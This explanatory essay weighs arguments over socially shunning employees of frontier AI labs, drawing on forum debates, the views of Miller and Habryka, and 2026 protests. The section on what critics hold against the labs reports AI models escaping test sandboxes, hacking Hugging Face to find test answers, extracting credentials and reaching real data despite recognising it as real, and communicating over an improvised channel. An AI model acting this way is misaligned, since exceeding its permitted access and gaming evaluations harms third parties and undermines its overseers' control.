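# Should People Who Work at AI Labs with Criticised Safety Records Be Socially Sanctioned?

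## What social sanction means here, and how the question arose

A social sanction is a penalty that private people impose on someone for a perceived wrong, without using force or the law. It can range from a reproach to expulsion from a community. Since 2022, people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence have argued over whether employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems should face such penalties for their work. Most of the direct argument took place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. LessWrong is an older forum about reasoning, with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Many of the people who write on these forums believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and some of the friends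 and fellow members they see at parties work at the companies in question.

### Who works at a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in the summer of 2024, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

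People do very different jobs at these companies. Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful, for example by training a larger model or finding a more efficient way to train one. Safety work aims to make AI systems controllable or less harmful, whether or not it succeeds. Support staff, such as recruiters, lawyers, lobbyists, salespeople and the engineers who maintain the computers, keep the company running and sell its products.

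The line between capabilities and safety is harder to draw than the definitions suggest. Some people have argued that safety research needs more capable systems to study. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a 2023 EA Forum post, grants that this argument once had some force, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, showed safety researchers which kind of system to concentrate on. The post doubts that the argument still holds. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* defines safety work more strictly. In other industries, the commenter says, engineers make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for, where it runs and who uses it, whereas the leaders of AI labs want a machine for everyone and every use. Critics call it safety-washing when a company presents commercial or capabilities work as safety work. Anyone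 who wants to penalise capabilities staff and spare safety staff has to decide who belongs in which group, and job titles are not always enough to tell them apart.

### From a private word to public shaming

The mildest sanction is private criticism, such as a friend saying over dinner that the job does harm. Loss of respect goes a little further, since people think less of the employee and let it show. Some will refuse to be friends with the employee at all. A group can exclude the employee from its events or from the community. Other employers can refuse to hire former lab staff. Public shaming, the condemnation of a named person before a wide audience, is the most severe because the person has no say over who joins in and little chance of undoing it. This order is rough, since someone might well mind losing one close friend more than a week of abuse from strangers.

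Shunning, or ostracism, falls in the middle of the range and means refusing someone company, friendship or group membership because of what they do. Stigma is a shared negative judgement of everyone in a category, here those who share an occupation or employer. It can affect people whom nobody has criticised individually, and others can hold it without knowing what a particular employee does.

Even mild forms of social sanction are contested. The 2023 post *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asks effective altruists to leave each other's career choices alone unless someone invites feedback. Yet it also calls it fair to tell safety staff at a lab that their approach will fail, or that they should consider moving elsewhere. It rules out telling them that their choice of employer makes them "AI capabilities people" with no serious interest in safety. Allowing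 critics to suggest a move is somewhat at odds with asking them to leave career choices alone, but the post seems to distinguish between criticising someone's plan and attacking their sincerity.

Social sanction here does not include threats or violence, which none of the positions in this report defends. It also excludes regulation and prosecution, because they need the state. Criticism of a company as a company is excluded too, since many people criticise a company freely but would never snub one of its engineers.

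### What critics hold against the labs

The most serious item in the record is a break-in from July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on the 21st of that month. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. As early as late May, an internal team had noticed AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not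 in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its reply, OpenAI conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of the models it planned to release, moved staff to security and safety, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a test.

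The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and it continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the aims that training had given the model. It added that it would approach the fixes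 as if it alone were responsible.

Google's case became public later, in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google saw no need to announce the incidents because they had not harmed the companies, and it did not consider them misalignment because the model had stopped by itself. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security vice president, as saying that the model had "guessed credentials to access websites it thought were part of the test". Meta also disclosed a breach, and said, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026),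 that its model had neither escaped a secure test space nor carried out an advanced attack. ETV Bharat adds that Anthropic had by then reported a fourth incident.

An older complaint concerns Anthropic's promise, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that promise with non-binding public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor,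 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, an undated forum post, complains that nothing stops a lab with a safety programme from building ever larger models, not even its own former promises.

More disputes followed in the autumn. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of them said the company had done so because they put safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacked Anthropic for privately circulating a draft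 federal law that would make it very hard for anyone to halt a dangerous training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication.

People disagree over whether all this amounts to recklessness, which ordinarily means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. OpenAI's account of what happened in July describes something closer to negligence, since some staff had the signals and others did not understand them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and had the most reason to be angry, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Anthropic's search of its files looks careful, though it began only after a competitor's failure. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks companies should move as fast as they can and pause when they feel things are out of control. President Trump rejects limits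 on AI development because he fears losing the lead over China.

But the critics' main charge is that AI companies knowingly take a serious risk, and this charge does not depend on the incidents. Amodei, as Wiblin notes, puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, yet his company still builds it. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said in September 2026 that frontier development should slow down. A reader can take this as a sign of good faith or as an admission of the risk. Either way, a verdict on the company would not settle what to think of the people who work there.

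### From a forum thread to the street

In 2022 an exasperated EA Forum user asked in a short post why they kept meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople at effective altruist gatherings, when the community seemed to agree that such work was about the worst thing a person could legally do. The author compared the researchers to lobbyists for the nuclear arms industry, who they thought would surely be ostracised, and complained that the community's norm of assuming good motives and staying friendly made the subject almost impossible to raise. The author argued that people care about their status among effective altruists, so the community should not give status to those who do the opposite of good.

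The replies raised many of the arguments that came up later. One commenter thought that careful people at the labs had done valuable work and that ostracising them would be a huge error. Another pointed out that the safety community was far smaller than the field it proposed to shun, and could end up driving people away from safety work. A third defended a few years of capabilities work as the best available training for a later career in safety, and the author answered that few people seemed to go on to that later career. Others promised to tell capabilities researchers that their work was harmful while staying cordial, and one said they would not associate with them. The author later proposed instead that people earn the benefit of the doubt by making specific pledges. About four years later, the commenter who had made the training argument wrote that the author had been closer to the truth,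 but that both of them should first have asked whether anyone could tell capabilities research from safety research.

Between 2023 and 2025 the exchanges grew longer and positions became firmer. In response to the plea to stop criticising people who "sell out", *Selling out to AI companies is bad* argued that lab jobs keep people quiet through non-disclosure agreements, hopes of being hired and loyalty to friends. Writers who thought some stigma was right disagreed about who should face it, and one insisted that being responsible for building such systems was very different from being associated with building them.

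By 2026 the hostility had spread well beyond the forums. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March, and that about 400 marched to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, also put the July crowd in the hundreds. The organising group, Stop the AI Race, demanded only that each lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. Later that month its members stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and planned to return daily, according to L.A. Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*.

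These protests mostly targeted firms and their leaders. The July marchers publicly shamed two very powerful men, Altman and Amodei, by chanting expletives against them. On 17 September the protesters also called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) counted dozens of marchers, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen, beside a business conference that had drawn some 43,000 people to the city. On 19 November AI researchers were among the protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut, as Katsuyama (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. The disapproval extended beyond these small crowds and beyond AI labs. Xataka's *En Silicon Valley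 hay trabajadores de las grandes tecnológicas* relays accounts of Palantir and Tesla employees who hide their employer from dates.

### Four positions

Defenders of shunning and stigma, including the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, argue that people who build dangerous systems deserve moral condemnation, and that outsiders who cannot affect their salaries can still lower their status. The argument relies on complicity, which is responsibility for a wrong that others commit but that one knowingly contributes to.

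Opponents of shunning reply that many employees have honestly reached a different view of the risks, and that driving out conscientious people would leave the work to less scrupulous ones. The dispute depends largely on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. It also depends on the choice between what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (leaving a failing organisation) and voice (protesting from within it).

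Others hold companies and governments responsible. Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, told the L.A. Times that the problem was "not the companies themselves being evil" but the race between them. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people each contribute a little to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

Advocates of limited and selective sanctions would fit the penalty to the person's role and conduct, or withdraw particular favours, as *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* proposes. Some favour reintegrative shaming, which means disapproving of an act while leaving the person a way back into the group. They also have to ask who has standing to blame, that is, who is entitled to blame another person given their own conduct and relation to the matter. Someone who spent years recommending lab jobs may not have much standing.

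Some of the disagreement between these camps is moral, and no amount of evidence would resolve it. A good part is factual: whether stigma deprives an industry of workers, how people behave once others shun them, and whether employees who stay can change what a lab does.

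## The case for shunning and stigma

Geoffrey Miller and Oliver Habryka have made the fullest case for treating lab employees worse because of their work. Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who worked on neural networks in the 1990s. Habryka runs LessWrong. Both think the labs' work could well lead to human extinction.

Advocates of shunning and stigma give four reasons between them, which people arguing on forums tend to conflate. The reasons are that lab employees deserve condemnation, that condemnation will make fewer people want the job, that nobody will believe warnings about AI from people who stay on good terms with those building it, and that a community need not trust people who damage its aims. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the rest, because each depends on different claims being true, but all four assume that taking the job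 is wrong.

### Why the job might always be wrong

Joe Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. When software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab, he always says no, and he explained why in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025). He argues that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that none of them has a workable way to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. In his view, each advance therefore brings extinction closer, and he expects that helping will be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

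Rogero applies this to safety staff as well. He thinks most safety work at a lab either helps the company build its next model or gives it an excuse to do so. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers gave researchers some control over what it wrote, but also made chatbots fit to sell. Engineers can treat a test for dangerous abilities as a score to improve, and research into how a model works internally may suggest ways to make the next one more efficient. Rogero credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, and he has said elsewhere that he supports many forms of alignment work, though he expects most of them to fail. He objects to doing such work inside a company that will use whatever it can to build stronger systems.

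Rogero also answers the usual reasons for joining. A newcomer who hopes to blow the whistle will probably not see the important secrets, since companies keep those for senior people. They will also get only one chance to speak, perhaps without a single piece of evidence that would convince outsiders. Someone who hopes to steer the company has to gain influence without absorbing its outlook, then push for changes that threaten its income. Someone who wants the experience could already do good research elsewhere if they are good enough to be hired. Rogero partly concedes the replaceability argument, since a safety-minded engineer may add no more to capabilities than the person who would otherwise have the job. But the argument holds only if that engineer also improves safety and has nothing better to do outside. Rogero thinks there is plenty to do, at research groups such as METR and Redwood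 and policy organisations such as RAND.

Rogero's reasons don't fully support his "always". They show that most people joining now would do little good inside, which leaves room for exceptions, and he himself calls the conclusion a very strong default. The harm from taking the job may also be small if somebody else would do the same capabilities work. Rogero calls the job a mistake but doesn't ask anyone to snub the people who take it, and a bad career choice doesn't by itself settle how friends should treat the person who made it.

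### Desert

Miller made the moral charge most plainly in a 2025 comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post in which Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged people to say what they really believe about AI. Miller agreed, and added that people judge other people, not just abstract forces such as competition between companies. He wanted critics to have the courage to call people evil when they do evil things, whether they lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it on social media.

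His case against individual employees begins with the size of the risk. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50%. He believes most staff know they are probably increasing that danger, and that companies pay them hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms. He adds that they could earn a good living in computer games or cybersecurity instead, and that the people whose lives they put at risk never consented.

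At least one person seems to fit this description. In the comments on *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Søren Elverlin recalled meeting an Anthropic developer at a party who worked on capabilities and put the chance of doom at 50%. When Elverlin asked about safety, the developer did not seem to have given it much thought. This is one critic's recollection of one conversation, so it cannot show how common such people are.

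The charge does not need a figure as high as Miller's. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and an engineer who raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would still add 8,000. But many people in AI expect it to cure diseases and make the world richer, and those benefits have to be weighed against the deaths. Miller calls the benefits of general AI speculative and a matter of faith. An engineer who puts the risk at one in 100,000 and expects AI to save millions of lives is not doing the same thing as the developer at the party, even if both write the same code.

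Disagreement about the risk is therefore a bigger problem for this argument than a low estimate of it. We usually blame people for what they knew or should have known. Habryka replied in the 2023 thread that a sane person's support for something does not excuse it, since very intelligent and reasonable people once supported Soviet communism. That is true, but it shows only that disagreement does not automatically excuse people. To judge whether a particular engineer's optimism is culpable, we would have to know how they arrived at it.

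Miller attributes this to money, which creates some difficulty for his argument. In a later comment about Anthropic, he wrote that almost anyone, however principled, would eventually give in to the greed, hubris and thrill of trying to build superintelligence, helped along by self-deception. If so, many employees do not fully know what they are doing, and most of their critics would have done the same for the money. The employees can still be blamed, since we do blame people for believing what suits them, but "evil" is a strange word for people who have given in to temptations that almost anyone would.

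Several people who share Miller's view of the harm objected to the word "evil". One commenter, who had protested outside the labs and supports stigma against working there, distinguished between doing evil and being evil, and thought that anyone who wrongly calls a person evil owes that person something significant. Another was happy to tell a researcher that their work was evil, but thought that calling the researcher evil would leave them no room to change their mind gradually. Miller replied that critics had spent a decade on respectful persuasion and that it had failed. He may be right, and that failure would be a reason to try something harsher, but it has no bearing on what an employee deserves.

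### Deterrence

In a 2023 essay, Miller had worked out how harsher treatment might slow AI. He entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy on how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to arrive by 2043. He defines AGI as AI that can do anything a capable person can. Most forecasters concentrate on how hard the technical problem is, but Miller pointed out that progress also needs workers and money, and that moral disgust could cut off both. He took no position then on whether this would be good, but later came to recommend it.

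The argument is that people value more than the salary in a job, and that AI researchers would miss their prestige. If the public came to see AI research as it sees arms dealing, Miller wrote, parents would disown researchers, people would stop dating them and landlords would turn them away. He thought AI researchers were unusually vulnerable because they have little practice at being unpopular and can easily get other well-paid work. He contrasted them with researchers in behaviour genetics and other long-vilified fields, who have become a self-selected group of stubborn and disagreeable people. That comparison is a slight problem for his argument, because it suggests that stigma also changes who stays in a field.

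In Miller's account, the disgust then spreads to investors, who do not want to own a tainted company, and to banks, landlords and even caterers, who start to refuse its business. Governments also find it easier to act. Miller thinks bans on chemical weapons after the First World War, and on human cloning in the 1990s, came fairly easily because the public already found these things repellent. He also expects people who think AGI research is evil to report it, which would save the state a lot of surveillance. He wants strict laws and treaties too, but in 2025 he argued that stigma could work very quickly because people can act on it without waiting for new rules.

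One commenter thought a boycott of AI companies would achieve more than shunning their developers, because developers mostly spend their time with each other and with technology optimists, who have no reason to drop them. Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows, and that a campaign by everyone who knows a developer would do more. This does not refute the commenter's point about social circles, since the friends whose absence would hurt a developer most are usually the ones who see nothing wrong with the job. Effective altruists and rationalists (as LessWrong's regulars call themselves) are a partial exception, since some of those who worry about AI live with people who build it.

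Another commenter argued that whether shaming works depends on how many people already share the moral view behind it. Shaming meat-eaters may work where nearly everyone thinks eating meat is wrong, but where few people think so, calling meat-eaters evil makes onlookers choose between the accuser and the accused, and they may well choose the accused. Miller accepted that a tiny minority can provoke a backlash, but said polls show that most people already worry about AI and don't realise how many others do. The commenter himself had quoted a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. However, agreeing with that statement takes no effort, and most of the 55% would probably still rent a flat to an engineer from an AI lab.

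Miller also appealed to history, saying that campaigners against slavery, misogyny and landmines all relied on moral stigma. Laws seldom work well without it, he said, because police and soldiers enforce a rule more willingly when they think it is right. The commenter found this partly persuasive, but noted that campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels had targeted companies, executives and politicians, and had mostly left the researchers alone. If so, Miller's proposal is nearly untested. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who joined the thread doubted that it would be effective.

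Stigma can deter lab employees whether or not they are guilty of anything. It works only if they care what others think and have somewhere else to go, regardless of what they know. Contempt could drive out an honest optimist as easily as a cynic, and perhaps more easily. The public does not need to understand the danger either. Miller expected public disgust to start with lost jobs, AI pornography and drone killings, well before many people worried about extinction.

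If the risk were small, or experts disagreed about it, stigma might deter people just as effectively, and so do harm. Miller believes that intelligence research, evolutionary psychology and behaviour genetics promised society great benefits until political demonisation crushed them. If he is right about those fields, people can stigmatise useful research out of existence without anything in the process revealing their mistake. Anyone who wants to use stigma therefore has to be very confident about the risk beforehand.

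Advocates of stigma also have to keep it under control. Miller opposes violence, which he thinks discredits any movement that uses it, and he hoped for just enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. A sympathetic reader replied that nobody could control public anger that precisely. Unlike Miller, the reader did not see this as a reason for caution.

### Credibility

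The third argument, made by Miller, is that if critics accuse the industry of recklessly gambling with every child's life but decline to ostracise the people doing it, nobody will take the accusation seriously. He compares the critics to parents, who would denounce anyone who threatened their child and rally others against that person. If the parents had the person round for dinner instead, the neighbours would conclude that there was no threat.

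Soares had made a milder point in the post itself. He wrote that listeners pick up social cues, so they respond differently to someone who seems ashamed of worrying about AI than to someone who treats the danger as obvious. Miller applies this to the company a speaker keeps as well as their tone. He also argues that critics are friendly to lab employees because they are friends, housemates and old classmates, with the same tastes and kind of intelligence. One of the commenters who objected to the word "evil" agreed that this was partly true and a bad reason to go easy on anyone.

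Miller's reasoning applies only to people who already think the risk is high. Someone who puts it at 50% and spends every weekend with capabilities researchers would need to explain why, while someone who thinks it is tiny can keep those friends without hypocrisy. Disagreement among experts doesn't affect this reasoning, because it concerns whether critics act as if they believe what they say. For the same reason, shunning cannot show that the critics are right, since members of a doomsday cult may also shun outsiders sincerely.

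The argument is also awkward because it has little to do with the employee. Their former friends would look just as alarmed regardless of what the employee knew or what other jobs they could have taken. An innocent person would therefore lose those friends in order to convince a third party.

The third party may not be convinced. People have many reasons to stay friendly with someone whose work they think is terrible, including the hope of talking them out of it, and most onlookers know this from their own families. One commenter predicted that anyone who had met lab employees would find it disingenuous to call them evil. Kaj Sotala, who had expected to like Miller's talk, thought it demonised much of the AI safety community and would lead a sympathetic audience to discount the people who had done most to understand the problem.

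In the thread, Soares thought it fair to ask whether someone who believes that building superintelligence is evil, but avoids the word out of social discomfort, lacks courage. But he did not want a debate under his post about whether lab employees are evil, because he expected the controversy to distract from everything else. Critics can also show that they are sincere by making sacrifices, such as turning down a lab's job offer or refusing its money. The need to be believed is a good reason to speak plainly, but it is a reason to shun people only if those other ways of showing sincerity fail.

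### Trust and membership

In March 2023, Habryka argued that in a community that exists to improve the world, a career should affect someone's standing, because most of what people do for or against the world, they do through their careers. He was replying to *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, whose author later explained that the plea was meant for safety staff. Habryka said he knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities work and would respect a person less for doing it. Unless they had a very good reason or made some other major contribution, he would not want them as a member in good standing. His argument does not depend on other people seeing the sanction or, on its face, on condemning the person.

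Habryka was still open to trading with such people, and might want their advice or occasional intellectual contributions, but he did not want them to benefit from the community's "infrastructure, trust and institutions". Those benefits could include an introduction to a funder, a job recommendation, or a friendly hearing for a half-finished idea. Similarly, an animal-welfare group can refuse to admit the manager of a factory farm without wishing the manager any harm. Habryka feared that effective altruism might do more harm than good because it encouraged so many people to work on AI capabilities with flimsy justifications. Withdrawing its help would at least stop it from adding to the problem.

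This argument requires less evidence than Miller's moral charge does. Habryka admits that any individual employee may have a good reason he has not heard, but he thinks each of them is probably causing great harm, and he acts on that probability. People decide whom to trust this way all the time, though it would be a terrible rule for a court. A commenter called levin suggested politely telling employees that their work seems harmful and seeing what they say. If the answer is poor, either their motives or their judgement must be bad, and both are grounds for trusting them less. Levin thought that asking staff at FTX such questions could have been incredibly valuable. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes and stole from his customers.

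Habryka reacts differently to people in safety jobs, but he considers safety-washing easy and common, and he thinks worse of someone who works on capabilities and calls it safety. Deceiving your friends about your job gives them a reason to trust you less, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

The rest of the argument does depend on the size of the risk. If the risk were negligible, capabilities work would not damage the community's aims and there would be no reason to withhold anything. But a risk far below 50% could still justify refusing a recommendation, because nobody has a right to one and a moderate harm would be reason enough to refuse. The employee's knowledge and alternatives matter little, except as part of the very good reason the employee might offer.

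Disagreement inside the community complicates this case. Habryka said that almost everyone he knew in the field now wished for more time, but he was describing only his acquaintances. Larks, another commenter in the thread, agreed that one may criticise a harmful job without being asked, and compared it to stopping a friend from driving drunk. Yet Larks also thought that effective altruists at the labs often did good, because a safe outcome depends on AI workers caring about safety. If many members think like Larks, excluding lab staff would mean that one faction had decided what the community's aims require. A group of friends can settle this among themselves, but a movement that has thousands of members and hands out money and jobs would have to explain who made the decision.

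This also seems to be at least partly a punishment. Someone whose friends, housing and job prospects all come from one community will suffer just as much from losing their standing as from a deliberate penalty. Habryka went further than withholding favours. He called capabilities work done for money, even money for charity, more reprehensible than Bankman-Fried's theft. When a commenter objected, he allowed that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried did, and that fraud crosses clearer lines, but he still thought both deserved a strong response. That is a judgement about what people deserve, which is Miller's subject. One reader of the thread said it was the first time they had seriously wondered whether effective altruism was a sect.

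### Where Miller and Habryka part

The two men argued directly in September 2025, after Miller told a conservative conference in Washington that there should be a global campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. In the comments, Miller widened this to anyone associated with building it. Habryka wanted serious social consequences for the people responsible, combined with regulation and financial pressure, but he objected to the word "associated" because it could include people who make self-driving cars and even people who work on stopping AI. He cared more about getting the public to understand the real risks than about stigma. Miller replied that this was very reasonable and that he largely agreed. He said he objected only to people trying to build a "Sand God", not to narrow AI.

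That settled the question of self-driving cars, but the labs' safety staff remained in dispute. Miller, in his comment on Soares's post, had included them among the "Bad Guys" because he regards their work as public relations. Habryka gives them some credit if their jobs are honestly labelled. Miller's position is easier to apply because it requires knowing only where someone works, but it condemns people who took the job to prevent what he fears.

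They also disagree about what should happen to the person. Habryka says critics should not be unkind, and should not pressure people by implying that everyone agrees. Miller's plan depends on that pressure. He wants developers to feel the most intense shame of their lives, followed by several months of despair and ostracism, before he offers them a path to redemption through exposing their former employers, telling the public what they saw and joining the fight against superintelligence. Habryka doesn't require these steps, and says a person can keep or regain good standing by having a very good reason or by contributing a lot in some other way.

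Miller hopes to empty the labs, but he would have engineers face months of further disgrace after they quit before they are welcomed. This gives an engineer who is thinking of quitting a reason to stay. Deterrence would work better if the welcome began on the day the engineer resigned, so the months of suffering make sense only as deserved punishment.

Miller also opposes some ostracism. In the same period he complained that people in AI safety ostracise anyone who seems to be on the political right, and he condemned excluding political rivals generally. Yet he also wants to stigmatise people who defend AI companies on social media. They are only expressing an opinion, so the defence that building a dangerous machine is an act while voting Republican is an opinion would not cover them. Habryka had applied his own idea of membership to Miller, writing that he liked some of Miller's work but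 did not consider him a member in good standing because of the way he insulted people on Twitter.

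## The case against shunning: honest disagreement and worse outcomes

People who reject shunning usually give one of two reasons. Some think lab employees don't deserve it, because many of them have thought about the danger and honestly concluded that their work helps. Others think shunning would make AI more dangerous, whatever the employees deserve. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, is about as pessimistic as Miller. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, but in the same post he complained that the world was vilifying OpenAI too much.

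### What the employees believe

The best-known plea on behalf of lab staff was narrower than its title suggests. A writer using the name Eevee posted *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* on 5 March 2023, after hearing a party guest in the San Francisco Bay Area tease a friend about working for a large AI organisation. The first version objected to setting "AI capabilities" people against "true" safety people, and many readers took it as a defence of staff who make AI more powerful. Eevee crossed the phrase out and clarified that the post was about people who work on AI safety at large labs. In the comments, Eevee said it seemed morally wrong for engineers with plenty of other options to choose capabilities research. The post therefore does little to defend most of the people Miller wants to shame. Readers disliked it anyway, and its score stood at minus four.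 One reader withdrew a downvote after the correction but still disagreed.

Eevee argued that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job. The employee may want the salary, trust the company's plan, or expect to do good personally even if the company does harm. People also resent advice they didn't ask for. Since nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, people who are trying in good faith should cooperate.

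Several commenters pointed out that if hidden motives and dislike of advice were reasons not to criticise someone, almost no one could be criticised. Levin said the same reasoning would rule out criticising people who advertise cigarettes. Jeff Kaufman said that if he were breeding chickens to need less feed, so that more people could afford meat, or engineering bird flu to spread between mammals, his friends would be quite reasonable to try to talk him out of it. These examples count against staying silent, but they don't support shunning, because his friends couldn't change his mind if they had stopped speaking to him.

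Eevee's point about good faith is more important. One commenter on *agrippa's shortform*, the 2022 complaint about meeting capabilities researchers at effective altruist gatherings, suggested three things a thoughtful employee could believe in good faith. The first is that AI might relieve poverty and disease, so delaying it would hurt the people it could have helped. The second is that labs need safety-conscious staff to release advanced systems responsibly. The third is that a few leading companies could agree to slow down more easily than many could. The commenter thought the point about staff very strong and gave the other two some weight.

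Employees may also put the risk lower than their critics do. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher in Boston, notes that some reasonable people have heard and worked through all the arguments for doom and still put its probability below 10%. A lower estimate doesn't excuse employees unless they also have some reason to think that their own work doesn't raise the risk, or that its benefits justify raising it.

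Critch shows that someone can have such a reason even while expecting human extinction. In 2023 he thought OpenAI had reduced the risk of extinction on balance, because its products were useful enough to attract attention and faulty enough to get the public talking about AI in concrete terms. Miller's charge would not apply to someone who agreed with him, since they could join OpenAI with a clear conscience. But Critch wrote this three years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so someone joining today would have more to explain.

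*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how someone might arrive at such a belief. In late 2022 Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract with OpenAI when one of Anthropic's founders invited him to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said that the government would do nothing until far too late. The founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him. Looking back, Vendrov thinks he decided to join Anthropic at that moment. Vendrov seems to have been sincere, and the founder may have been right about Washington. But Vendrov had no obvious way to check, and he was listening to a charming man whose company wanted to hire him.

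One of Miller's targets, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied to him in the thread under Soares's post that they took the risk from AI very seriously and that this was "precisely why" they worked at the lab. By then other commenters were debating whether Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, had been evil or thoughtless. The researcher, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. They were willing to talk to people who disagreed with them, but did not look forward to talking to anyone who compared them to Nazis, whether or not that person boycotted them. They had originally written that being ostracised by such people was a nice bonus, but later toned down the wording.

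One participant explained that they had brought up Eichmann only to work out what "evil" means. Another, who was also Jewish, defended the comparison, arguing that many lab employees pursue their careers without ever judging the consequences of their work. That may be true of many, but the researcher had judged the consequences and reached a different conclusion.

A third commenter, who had often appreciated the researcher's contributions, said that this was not enough. The commenter wrote that if the critics are even roughly right about the risk, people at the labs are committing the greatest atrocity in history, and that the researcher ought to be able to see how a sane person could think so. The commenter did respect some lab employees, all of whom treated their jobs as a momentous responsibility in which a mistake could do unprecedented harm.

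On this standard, sincerity alone is not an excuse. A surgeon who honestly believes a new operation is safe is still reckless if he never looked up how many patients died in the trial. Similarly, we can blame an optimistic engineer for never examining the case against the job. It is much harder to blame one who has read the critics, has an answer to them, and can say what would make them resign. This engineer may still be wrong and do terrible harm, but we don't usually punish people for being wrong about a hard question.

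There may be fewer such engineers than the amount of disagreement suggests. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* thought that conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons more people did not openly oppose working at the labs. The commenter added that most people cannot judge whether someone could improve a lab from the inside, so they defer to others. If so, the number of thoughtful people who tolerate lab jobs is weak evidence that the jobs are tolerable. But the critics also have followers who defer to them, and if a community gave status to people who condemned the labs, some members would soon condemn them just to conform.

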